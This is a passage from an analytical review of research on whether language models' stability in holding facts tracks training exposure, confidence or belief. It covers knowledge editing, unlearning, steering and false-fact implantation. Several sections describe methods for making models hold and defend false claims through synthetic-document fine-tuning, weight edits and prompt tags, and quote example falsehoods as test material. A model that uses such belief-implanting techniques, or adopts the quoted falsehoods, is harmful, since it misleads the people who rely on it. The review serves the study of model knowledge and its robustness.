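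Answer probability barely changed with the option's popularity, though it should have risen if it mainly reflected how often a model had seen a name. This counts against explaining confidence by exposure to the name alone, but not against explaining it by exposure to the fact. Marguerite of Valois may appear in far more documents than Marie de' Medici and still appear less often with the subject of the question. Stated ratings may depend more on fame than probabilities do. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.312 with the subject's page views but only 0.211 with whether it had known the fact, while Claude's correlated about equally with both (0.384 and 0.387). Abdallah and colleagues did not challenge the models' answers, so their study can't show whether a model that confidently chose a famous name would keep that answer when challenged.

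### Changing confidence while exposure stays the same

All of these studies compare different facts, which differ in exposure as well as confidence. Changing a model's confidence in a single fact would hold exposure fixed without the need to measure it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an experiment of this kind, but it measures abstention rather than how firmly the model holds a fact.

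The researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. A rise of 0.1 in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, which they measured by how often GPT-4o was correct over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They did not control for popularity or exposure, so this part of the study cannot separate the effect of confidence from the effects of those two factors.

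For the causal test, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a network's activations while it processes a prompt. They worked with Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could access, and chose questions it had answered correctly. For 25 of these, the chosen answer was much more probable than abstaining (0.64 against 0.12 on average). For another 25, the two were nearly level (0.29 against 0.27). They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a direction associated with high confidence. On new questions, steering away from high confidence led Gemma to abstain 66.5% of the time, while steering toward it reduced abstention to 7.0%. The model's training was the same in both conditions, so exposure cannot explain the difference.

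It is less certain that the researchers changed confidence itself. They built the direction from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it may represent readiness to answer. Their statistical analysis attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma abstained whenever the abstain option was the most probable one, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the outcome it is meant to explain. Accuracy on the questions Gemma did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as steering moved from low to high confidence, as one would expect if steering made it answer harder questions that it would otherwise have abstained on.

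Abstention also differs from resistance to challenge. A model that declines to name the director of *Supercock* has not been shown a rival answer, whereas a model that has just read about David Nutter must choose between two names. The same steering could make it keep Trikonis, or it could raise the probability of whichever name was already more probable, which might be Nutter after the contradicting sentence. A researcher could test this by steering a model before it reads a contradiction and checking whether it keeps its original answer more often. The separate-effects account predicts that it would not, because confidence would have no effect of its own on stability.

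## Editing, unlearning and fine-tuning facts of different popularity

Editing, unlearning and fine-tuning change the model's weights, which a contradicting sentence in the prompt does not, so they come closer to testing how firmly the model stores a fact. Popularity often predicts whether a fact survives these tests too, but popular facts are harder to change or remove in some experiments and easier in others.

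### What an edit changes

Many editing methods treat a layer of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "The director of The Dark Knight is", the layer receives a key, the activations that identify the film, and produces a value, the activations that push the model toward "Nolan". The layer's weights, W, turn keys into values. To make the model say "Nutter", an editing program works out which value would produce that name and changes the weights by an amount Δ. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, describe a method called MEMIT, which looks for the Δ that minimizes

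‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and new values of the edited facts, K₀ and V₀ are the keys and existing values of facts that should stay the same, and λ sets the weight on preserving them. AlphaEdit, a later method, allows only changes that leave the outputs for K₀ unchanged.

A reworded question can produce a different key. In the simplest case, with one edited fact and no second term, the smallest change that works affects other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited one. If the reworded question's key has the same length as the original and a cosine of 0.6 with it, it gets 60% of the intended change. Nolan may then stay ahead of Nutter, even though the edit works perfectly on its own prompt.

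Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used MEMIT and ROME, a similar method that changes a single layer, to edit false answers from the CounterFact dataset into Llama-2-7B-chat. The table gives the percentage of responses containing the new answer and the percentage containing the original one.

| Prompt after the edit | ROME, new | ROME, original | MEMIT, new | MEMIT, original |
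|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 99.9 | n/a | 99.9 | n/a |
| Equivalent wording | 74.7 | 2.2 | 78.2 | 2.0 |
| The edited prompt after a text about the subject | 55.7 | 26.3 | 81.2 | 14.5 |
| The same text, with a pronoun for the subject | 21.3 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| A user doubts the new answer | 16.9 | 40.7 | 24.2 | 33.9 |

The researchers had removed the original answer from the Wikipedia text about the subject, so the model could not have copied it from there. The model could have copied the answer in some of the cases in the last row, because one of the two doubting prompts suggested it.

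An edit can fail without the original answer surviving. On paraphrased prompts, ROME's edits failed about 25% of the time, but the original answer appeared in only 2.2% of responses. In many cases there may have been no original answer to recover, because before editing the model completed only 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts correctly, or 57.0% when the prompts began with examples of the expected format. Subtracting an edit's success rate from 100% can therefore greatly overstate how many facts survived.

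### Popular facts and reworded questions

Ma and colleagues also sorted the facts by three measures of popularity: the subject's monthly page views, its number of connections in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between subject and answer in Wikidata. They call the last one co-occurrence, but it doesn't count texts that mention both, so none of the three tracks how often a model saw the fact.

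Editing success fell slightly with popularity on the edited prompts and much more on reworded ones. With ROME, success on the most popular facts was below average by about 14 percentage points when facts were sorted by page views, 21 by connections and 9 by paths. With MEMIT, the gaps were about 11, 13 and 7 points. Testing only the edited prompts would have missed most of this effect.

Part of this trend may come from facts the model never knew, as in the tests with contradicting text. The model recalled popular facts somewhat better, with rank correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 for most kinds of fact. So the trend would be stronger evidence if it held among facts the model had answered correctly before the edit.

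The researchers recorded a form of confidence before editing. They calculated the perplexity of the original and new answers, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower perplexity means higher confidence. The earlier example of "Gus Trikonis", with a geometric mean of 0.56, would have a perplexity of about 1.8. For 16.2% of the CounterFact facts and 43.3% of those in a second dataset, the original answer's perplexity was no lower than the new answer's, so the model was no more confident in the original answer than in its replacement even before the edit.

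Ma and colleagues suggest that weakly remembered facts may be easier to edit, but they do not compare perplexity with edit success. They measured popularity, prior confidence (as perplexity) and edit success on CounterFact, so they could have tested whether perplexity predicts edit success among equally popular facts. That test would have controlled for popularity but not for how often the model saw each fact.

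### Famous subjects with unknown answers

Popularity and prior knowledge can affect editing differently. Pan and colleagues separated their effects in an experiment with about 2,000 questions from RealTimeQA, a dataset drawn from weekly news. They classed subjects as famous or unfamous by monthly page views, and facts as known or unknown by whether the model could answer correctly before the edit. The table shows the percentage of successful edits for Llama 3.1 8B.

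| Method | Known fact | Unknown fact | Famous subject | Unfamous subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| MEMIT | 42 | 49 | 48 | 42 |
| AlphaEdit | 84 | 88 | 88 | 82 |

Known facts were harder to edit, but facts about famous subjects were easier to edit. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern with all three methods. This pattern seems odd if fame reflects exposure, because exposure should make a fact both more likely to be known and harder to replace.

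News questions may explain this result. The researchers treated an edit as hard if the fact was known, the subject was not famous or the question began with "which". About 60% of their questions met at least one of these conditions, so the other 40% must have been about unknown facts with famous subjects. For example, a film star's page may get many views, but a recent event in the star's life may never have appeared in the training text. Adding that event gives the model a new detail about a subject it already represents well, with no old answer to remove. CounterFact edits replace a true answer with a false one, so the opposite popularity trends in the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

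The effect of prior knowledge is harder to interpret because Pan and colleagues do not say which new answer they installed when the model already knew the fact. If they installed the correct answer from the dataset, the model could already give it, and a lower success rate would be puzzling. If they installed a false answer, the result fits the idea that known facts are harder to replace. Repeating the AlphaEdit procedure five times raised success on known facts from 84% to 86%, compared with 88% on unknown ones, so any such effect was small.

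The study also doesn't break down its results by both knowledge and fame at once, for example by comparing known and unknown facts about equally famous subjects. The results by knowledge and the results by fame may come from different sets of edits. With MEMIT on the 3B model, success was 67% for known facts and 73% for unknown ones, so the overall rate should be between 67% and 73%. But success was 64% for famous subjects and 55% for unfamous ones, which puts the overall rate between 55% and 64%. The known-or-unknown label is also too coarse to show whether the model's confidence in the facts it knew predicted which edits failed.

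### General concepts and specific details

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how general a fact was instead of how popular it was. They changed facts in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn, with between 1 and 10,000 training examples. One broad question was what the DNA double helix is, and a specific one was when scientists discovered it. They report a lower limit on how well they could update broad facts.

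Exposure could contribute to this, since general concepts probably appear in more documents than particular dates. But general concepts also have more facts that depend on them, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The results are also weak, because accuracy at the three levels of generality stayed below about 24% in the main comparison, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

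The tests of related facts are more informative. After changing a fact stated in one direction ("Paris is the capital of France"), the team also asked about it in the other ("France has capital Paris"). The model often still gave the old answer to the reversed question. In open-ended answers, updated and related facts contradicted each other at a rate of 30% after editing and 12% after unlearning. If the model held the fact in a belief-like state, the change should have carried over to the reversed statement, so this result fits the separate-effects account better, though the editing method could also be at fault. The main experiments did not compare facts by popularity or prior confidence.

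### How confidence enters the unlearning step

Ordinary training raises the probability of the answers in the text. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, reverses this process to lower the probability of the facts to be removed, usually while ordinary training continues on facts that should stay. The size of each step depends on how confident the model already is.

Suppose a model could give only two answers, Nolan and Nutter, and had a separate adjustable score for each. If p is Nolan's probability, a small step of gradient ascent lowers his score in proportion to 1 − p, so the step is fifty times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Fine-tuning on "Nutter" instead lowers Nolan's score in proportion to p. A confident answer therefore gets a larger push, but its score must also fall further before the model's answer changes.

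Under these assumptions, if the starting probability is 0.99 instead of 0.90, making the two names equally likely takes about 10 times as much gradient ascent, but only about 1.8 times as much fine-tuning on the false name. Real facts share weights with many other facts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

This complicates the comparison in this article's title. Two facts with equal exposure might differ in answer probability because one answer is easier to guess from the subject's name. Gradient ascent would then remove the less probable answer sooner, so confidence would predict survival even after adjusting for exposure. That prediction would be correct, but it would not be evidence of belief because it would follow from how gradient ascent works.

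### Capitals and authors in OLMo

In the second part of their study, Krishnan and colleagues tested real facts in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, for which they could count exposure directly. The facts covered countries and their capitals, books and their authors, and a mixture from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the model's training data. They then split the facts in each dataset into three equal groups by count. The median count in the high group was at least 100 times that in the low group.

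They tried to remove 100 facts at a time from either the high-count or the low-count group, and trained the model on the middle group to limit damage to its other knowledge. They then asked it reworded questions and, separately, had it judge whether question-answer pairs were true or false. In every experiment, scores on both tests fell further for low-count facts.

For the high-count facts, performance on the reworded questions either fell less or fell while the true-false judgments stayed above 99%. In those cases the model had stopped giving the answer but could still recognize it. Testing only whether the model would name a capital would have suggested that it had forgotten the fact.

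This is the best evidence from real facts that exposure, rather than fame, predicts resistance to weight changes. It is still observational, and frequently mentioned capitals also differ from rarely mentioned ones in how many related facts the model knows. The team measured confidence before unlearning, as the probability of "true", but used it only to track how far each group's average fell. They did not test whether facts with higher starting probabilities survived longer, within or across the groups.

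### When popularity works in both directions

*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduced DUET, a benchmark of 28,600 questions that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer. It scores a fact's popularity by adding the Wikipedia link counts of the subject and the answer. As with Menangle Park, a famous country can make an obscure fact look popular. For example, the fact that Cayenne is in France scores slightly higher than the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

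In the main experiments, the team tried to remove either the 482 most popular or the 482 least popular facts about cities. They started from either the released model or a copy they had fine-tuned on all the DUET facts. They used gradient ascent, gradient difference (which adds ordinary training on facts to keep) and NPO (which penalizes the model for giving the unwanted answer a higher probability than the original model did). The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as judged by another language model.

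| Model | Method | Released, rare | Released, popular | Fine-tuned first, rare | Fine-tuned first, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient ascent | −22 | −11 | −27 | −60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient difference | −23 | −10 | −20 | −61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | −23 | −12 | −25 | −59 |
| Gemma 7B | Gradient ascent | +16 | −41 | −45 | −72 |
| Gemma 7B | Gradient difference | −6 | −35 | −44 | −2 |
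| Gemma 7B | NPO | +8 | −4 | −45 | −2 |

In the released Llama, popular facts lost about half as much accuracy as rare ones, but after fine-tuning they lost more than twice as much as rare ones. Borisiuk and colleagues found the same reversal in Llama with facts from several subject areas. The reversal did not occur with the unlearning method UNDIAL, where popular facts were more resistant than rare ones both before and after fine-tuning.

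Gemma's results are almost the opposite of Llama's. In the released model, accuracy fell more on popular facts than on rare ones, but after fine-tuning, accuracy on popular facts barely changed under two of the three methods. This is partly because the team had kept only facts Llama knew. Gemma got 21% of the rare ones right at the start, so it had little accuracy to lose on them.

The table covers one learning rate and doesn't support, in general, either of two conclusions that Borisiuk and colleagues draw: that popular facts are substantially harder to erase, and that Gemma shows the same qualitative patterns as Llama. They also report that popular facts in the fine-tuned models were harder to erase at lower learning rates, so whether popularity makes a fact harder or easier to erase may depend partly on the strength of the intervention.

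They also report that unlearning made the released Llama better at popular facts. That claim rests on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L rose from 0.77 to about 0.92 for popular facts, but the judged accuracy of the same answers fell from 92% to about 80%. The model may have begun to give shorter answers that matched the reference wording more closely when they were right. If so, it did not relearn the facts, and a wording score alone would be a misleading measure of whether they survived unlearning.

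The fine-tuning step showed the model popular and rare facts in the same format, so any difference in how well they survive afterward is unlikely to come from that recent exposure. It could come from earlier exposure or from overlap among the answers. Many popular city facts probably share a few famous countries as answers, and lowering the probability of "France" for one city might lower it for others.

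The study recorded the correct answer's probability and its rank among all tokens before unlearning, but reports them only as group averages. In the released Llama, the average rank was 34.2 for popular facts and 8.8 for rare ones. After gradient ascent, it was 41.8 for popular facts and 230.4 for rare ones. The popular answers started with a worse average rank but moved much less, the opposite of what we would expect if confidence made facts stable.

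However, these ranks may not measure confidence well. After fine-tuning, the model reproduced the reference answers almost word for word, yet the average ranks were even worse, at 59.9 and 111.3. A few extremely poor ranks could have skewed the averages, or the measurement may have used a different prompt format from the questions. It would be more informative to compare each fact's starting probability with whether the model retained that fact.

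### Answers that survive because they are easy to guess

A model can also keep answering correctly after unlearning because it doesn't need to remember the answer. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) treats an example as weakly memorized if a model would get it right without training on it. The paper finds that strongly memorized examples are harder to unlearn, when unlearning is judged against a model retrained without them. But accuracy on weakly memorized examples often stayed very high after unlearning, because the model could still infer the answer.

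The same could happen with facts such as a nationality that the model can guess from a name. On the several-causes account, such answers could add to the correlation between confidence and stability, but their survival would be weak evidence of how firmly the model stored them.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) proposes a difficulty score for each example, calculated before unlearning from the parts of the network the model uses to produce the answer. The score is meant to show where resistance to unlearning comes from, such as early attention layers or later ones. It might help separate stored answers from guesses, but a score that predicts which facts survive unlearning could still reflect how often the model saw them, unless researchers compare facts that appeared equally often.

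### Facts lost as a side effect

Fine-tuning can also damage facts that nobody is trying to change. DUET found some evidence of this by testing 500 other city facts after each round of unlearning. In the fine-tuned Llama, removing rare facts by gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the 500 only from 86% to 84%, but removing popular ones lowered it to 56%. This would make sense if the popular facts shared answers with many of the others. The results do not show which of the 500 facts the model lost, or whether it had been less confident of those beforehand.

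Some of these losses may be only apparent. In the OLMo experiments, unlearning often made the model worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words. But its scores did not fall on two tests that compare the probabilities of given options, even in runs where its free answers became much worse.

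## Experiments that set the exposure

Real facts that appear often in training text also tend to have more famous subjects and more related facts that the model knows. Researchers can adjust for these differences only if they can measure them. With invented facts, they don't need to adjust, because they decide how often the model sees each one. If they choose at random which made-up people get ten biographies and which get one, the two groups will differ in fame or importance only by chance.

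Inventing the facts also avoids having to count how often real ones appear in the training data. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), for example, one invented fact is that Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contains only statements of each fact, in various wordings. In the tests, the model must name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one, in formats that were absent from training.

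Most studies of this kind use biographies, following a design by Allen-Zhu and Li. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), for example, includes a biography of Gracie Tessa Howell, born in St. Louis. A program chose her birthplace, university and employer independently at random, so a model's confidence about one of them can't come from easy guessing based on her name or the other details. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) counts this independence as an advantage because a correct answer must come from recall instead of reasoning. It is also a drawback for studying belief, since a model cannot hold one detail about Howell more firmly because it fits with the rest.

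### One biography or ten

In the first part of their study, Krishnan and colleagues used made-up biographies of 10,000 people. Most people had one biography of six sentences, one for each detail, but a sixth of them, the high-count group, had ten biographies. Another sixth, with one biography each, served as the low-count group. The team trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people. That half included no one from the high-count or low-count group, so the models had to learn how to answer questions from it and apply this to people they had only read about.

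After 100 passes through the data, the models correctly completed about 99% of biographical details. They scored around 80% on questions about both groups of people, though they had improved faster on the high-count group.

The team then used gradient ascent to try to remove one detail at a time, such as the employers, from one group. They applied it only to questions ("Which company did ... work for?"), never to biographies, while continuing ordinary training on questions about the first half. In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the questions fell well below 20% for both groups, along similar curves. On this test alone, ten times the exposure would have seemed to make no difference. But when the model had to complete a biography up to the employer's name, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the high-count group.

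The high-count group also kept more in the three larger models and under SimNPO, which penalizes the probability of the unwanted answer after adjusting for its length. Refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know", was an exception because biography accuracy never fell below 98% for either group, so there was no loss for exposure to reduce. The team suggests that the models simply memorized the new reply, which they had not seen in pretraining.

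This is the clearest causal evidence that exposure can affect stability even when accuracy is similar. It doesn't show that exposure acts independently of confidence, because the team did not match the groups on confidence. A model that completes 99% of biographies in both groups might give the right employer a typical probability of 0.99 in one group and 0.999 in the other. In the earlier two-answer example, gradient ascent would take about ten times as long to bring an answer down to even odds from 0.999 as from 0.99. The similar fall in question accuracy is some evidence that the two groups started with similar probabilities on the questions, but they could still have differed on the biographies.

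The team could have used its data to test confidence more directly. Everyone within a group had the same number of biographies, so it could have checked whether the employers that survived unlearning were the ones to which the model had given a higher probability beforehand. But it reports only averages for each group.

The high-count group had more variety as well as more repetition. Each high-count person's details appeared in ten versions, while a low-count person's always appeared in the same words. *How do language models learn facts?* describes such variation as crucial for a model to learn a fact rather than memorize a passage. The biography test used new wordings, and the varied biographies prepared the model better for these. The 20-point gap is therefore the combined effect of frequency and variety. Repeating one unchanged biography ten times would have shown the effect of frequency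 alone.

### Absurd claims outlast ordinary ones

If exposure alone determined stability, two passages that a model had seen equally often should last equally long. Sun, Miller and colleagues tested this in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), using Google's PaLM-8B. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions and replies, two examples per step, and for a while replaced one of the two examples with a passage of their own. They then removed the passage and continued training.

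The passages came in three kinds. The first contradicted common knowledge, such as one claiming that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding "the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs". The second used the same keywords in sensible sentences, such as one about a spaceship with a single toilet. The third put the absurd passage's words in random order. To measure memory, the team checked whether the model could predict each keyword from the text before it.

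After the model had seen 200 rewordings of an absurd claim, it remembered the claim for at least 10,000 further training steps. Even after only ten presentations, it still recalled some of the keywords that many steps later. It forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much faster, so something besides the number of presentations must affect how long the model remembers a passage.

Surprise may be part of the explanation. In ordinary training, the lower the probability a model assigns to the next word, the more that word changes the weights, so an absurd sentence would have a larger effect than a mundane one shown equally often. But the scrambled text should have been at least as surprising, and the model soon forgot it. One difference is that "toilet" follows a meaningful cue in every rewording of the absurd story, whereas earlier words in scrambled text give little help in predicting the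 next one. Absurd claims may last because they are both surprising and consistent, but this explanation is tentative because the dataset has only five of them.

None of this requires belief, and the direction of the result is evidence against it, because a reader who weighed claims against everything else they knew would hold the story about Uranus least firmly. Learning the story also changed the model's other answers in a way that doesn't look like reasoning. The model used the digits of 79 when completing sentences about how fast mammals run and how far they travel. Believing that mammals arrived 79 million years ago would give it no reason to do this.

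Sun and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on changes in the weights, for why the model retained the absurd claim for so long. The changes caused by the claim and by the ordinary instructions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.003, so further training on instructions did little to undo what the claim had done. Two successive blocks of training on the claim, by comparison, produced changes with a cosine of 0.88. The team gives no such figures for the mundane text, so this doesn't explain why the model failed to retain it.

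### Testing how deeply a model believes an implanted fact

A model that can complete the story about Uranus may still deny that mammals came from there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested acceptance as well as memory. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the previous two experiments, and sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility:

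| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

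They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote for each fact. The second was AlphaEdit, with each fact broken into single-sentence edits. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

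The first depth tests checked whether the model used the fact without being reminded of it. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

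AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Both prompting and document training led the model to use most of the false facts in related tasks, but under pressure it often gave up the prompted facts and mostly kept those from documents. In the debates, the models trained on documents often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from them. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason made almost no difference.

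The exceptions were the egregious facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that their most absurd claims lasted longest. The two results are compatible because the tests differ, and a model can remember an absurd claim well and still be easily argued out of it. A study that tested stability only by keyword recall would rank these facts in nearly the reverse order of how firmly the model believes them.

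### The same probe reading with different resistance

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. Outside the egregious class, it mostly classified them as true and the facts they replaced as false. This happened with both prompting and document training, even though the prompted facts were much easier to dislodge. Facts with similar probe results can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist change. But the comparison uses the probe's yes-or-no classifications, and its probabilities might have differed between the two methods.

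A later study makes the same comparison with a prompted fact that the model is less inclined to treat as an instruction. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact, to try to make the model treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge. They then put a false fact in the tag that the model had never trained on. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated this fact as the model's own knowledge without mentioning the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

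To look for hidden disbelief, they translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, a false fact in the tag raised this count well above the usual level. In the fine-tuned model, the count was as low as for true facts, and about the same as in models trained on 10,000 documents about the false fact itself. But the fine-tuned model abandoned the fact more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authoritative sources against it. Further training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, narrowed but did not close this gap.

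Here one kind of model has seen no documents containing the specific fact, and the other has seen 10,000. Neither shows internal signs of disbelief, but the one with more exposure is more resistant. The separate-effects account predicts this result if the word count is a valid measure of confidence. The result also fits the belief-formation account if a belief has a depth that the count doesn't measure. The comparison doesn't isolate exposure either, because a fact in the prompt remains visible to the model as something it was told, which gives it a reason for doubt unrelated to frequency.

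### Confidence in the answer an implant must replace

An implanted false fact has to displace the model's existing answer, so each implant also tests how firmly the model held the original fact. To measure confidence before training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability predicted how well the implant would take hold, with r² near 0.6 on most of their tests. Facts the model had been more certain of were harder to displace. Asking the model to rate each false fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 gave much weaker predictions.

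The correlation between confidence and stability is strong, and every original fact faced the same number of contradicting documents. But the researchers controlled only the exposure of the false facts. The true ones kept whatever exposure they had in pretraining, and far more text depends on the inverse square law of gravity than on a golfer's career move. An r² of 0.6 means a correlation of about 0.77. For exposure to produce all of it, exposure would have to correlate at about 0.88 with both confidence and stability. That is much higher than the correlations between popularity and recall for individual facts, but these 24 facts were chosen to range from the almost unopposed to the fundamental, which would raise all the correlations. The inverse cube law may also have been harder to train into the model because so much else it had learned would have to change. The experiment can't separate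 these explanations.

The team also varied the number of documents, training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000. Most false facts began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000, and the egregious ones continued to take hold more firmly with more documents. The Bayesian agent of Hase and colleagues would behave similarly, since it needs more contradicting sentences to overturn an answer it has seen more often.

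### Forty thousand documents or one document many times

Some of the same experiments held the amount of training fixed and changed only the content of the documents. This is close to the comparison proposed earlier, between facts with equal exposure but different content.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of training steps constant but used fewer documents and repeated them more often. This made little difference for plausible facts. For one egregious fact, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once. In another experiment, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. With the fewest instructions, every document paraphrased a single description. More variety had little effect on the model's answers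 to direct questions about the fact but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirectly related tasks.

Two facts could therefore have the same exposure and look equally secure on direct questions, yet differ in how far the model has connected them to other facts it has learned. The better-connected fact would be more like a belief. But the extra variety added no independent evidence, and a model might learn better from varied text simply because it can't rely on one wording.

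To vary the documents' apparent reliability, the team rewrote them to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. This made no clear difference to how well the fact took hold. That result is less belief-like, because a model that treated the documents as testimony should have been at least somewhat sensitive to their source. Replacing technical language with plain language reduced acceptance on some tests, though it often made the documents more generic as well. Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with each other helped most. In this setting, the implanted facts depended on repetition, consistency and fit with prior knowledge, but hardly on the source.

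### Invented cities around a real one

Researchers can also keep the tested fact the same and control the model's exposure to the material that challenges it. Dies and colleagues used this design in P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), which they introduced in 2025 with the experiment that put 100 statements in front of a true one. The 2026 revision covers 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

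The true statement might be that Surat is in India. In one condition, the 100 statements before it concern familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". In another, they concern invented places, such as Norminsk in Jamoates. A program generated these names from common letter pairs, and the team removed any that matched real ones. One set of names imitates the spelling of the real examples and the other that of the fictional ones, so unusual spelling alone is unlikely to explain a difference in results between the invented and fictional conditions. The model then has to say whether the claim about Surat is true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of previously accepted true statements that models no longer called true.

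| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like the real examples | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, spelled like the fictional examples | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Familiar fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Familiar fiction, only what is true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

For medical statements, the third subject, the difference was less pronounced. The results were similar with 20 or 50 added statements instead of 100.

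The result shows that a fact can be stable in one context and unstable in another even when its exposure is fixed. It provides no evidence that frequently seen facts are more stable, because Surat's exposure is identical in every row of the table. The model may recognize Bikini Bottom as fiction and disregard it, but be unable to tell whether Norminsk is invented or just obscure. After it reads 100 such names, its confidence in real places may fall too. The model could also become more likely to choose "neither true nor false" because it has just read a long list of statements to which that option applies.

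Dies and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they checked how familiar each statement was by using the probability the models gave its last part, such as the country. Invented statements had the lowest average probability, followed by fictional ones. Like the exposure estimates of Merullo and colleagues, this check relies on a quantity that is also a confidence measure. That hardly matters for the invented names, whose exposure should be near zero by design, but the exposure of the fictional names remains a guess.

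In an exploratory analysis, the researchers grouped the statements that models gave up and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to suggest what each group had in common. Rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard", were a theme for 15 of the 21 models, and technical terms for 12. This fits the idea that facts with little exposure are fragile, but the researchers did not count how often any of the facts appeared in training text. Other themes were ambiguity, as with Lima, which is also a city in Ohio, and borderline definitions, such as whether a violin is a string. Models may give up such statements easily however often they have seen them.

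A version of the test with probes produced far fewer retractions, below 2% for cities, 4% for medical statements and 8% for word definitions. In this version, the models never read the 100 statements before the true one. The researchers labelled the invented or fictional statements as true, retrained the probe with those labels, and checked whether it still classified the original true statements as true. The activations for Surat were the same throughout. The low rates therefore show that relabelling barely moves the probe's boundary between true and untrue, but not that the models keep their beliefs internally when a misleading prompt changes their answers.

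### Late training as a substitute for pretraining

The biography experiment is the only one of these that controls a model's entire exposure to a fact from the beginning of training. Its models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on biographies and questions. Every biography presents its six details in the same order, with 50 possible sentences for each detail. The only detail that followed from another was the employer's city (Redmond for Microsoft, for example), and the team left it out of the unlearning because the models had learned it less well. Models like these might store facts much as larger ones do, but they contain almost nothing else for a belief to cohere with. The experiment therefore shows that exposure can produce stability without much else, but it doesn't show that exposure produces most of the stability in a large model.

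The implanted facts have the opposite problem. Llama 3.3 70B already knew a great deal, but its training on each false fact was concentrated at the very end. Each fact also appeared in 40,000 documents, whereas Diana Gabaldon's name appears near the title of her novel *Outlander* only about 24,500 times in Dolma. A fact from pretraining has to last while the model trains on trillions of tokens of other text. Slocum and colleagues tested their implants without any such interval, so some of the resistance they found may come from recency. Sun and colleagues did continue the training, but only for thousands of small steps.

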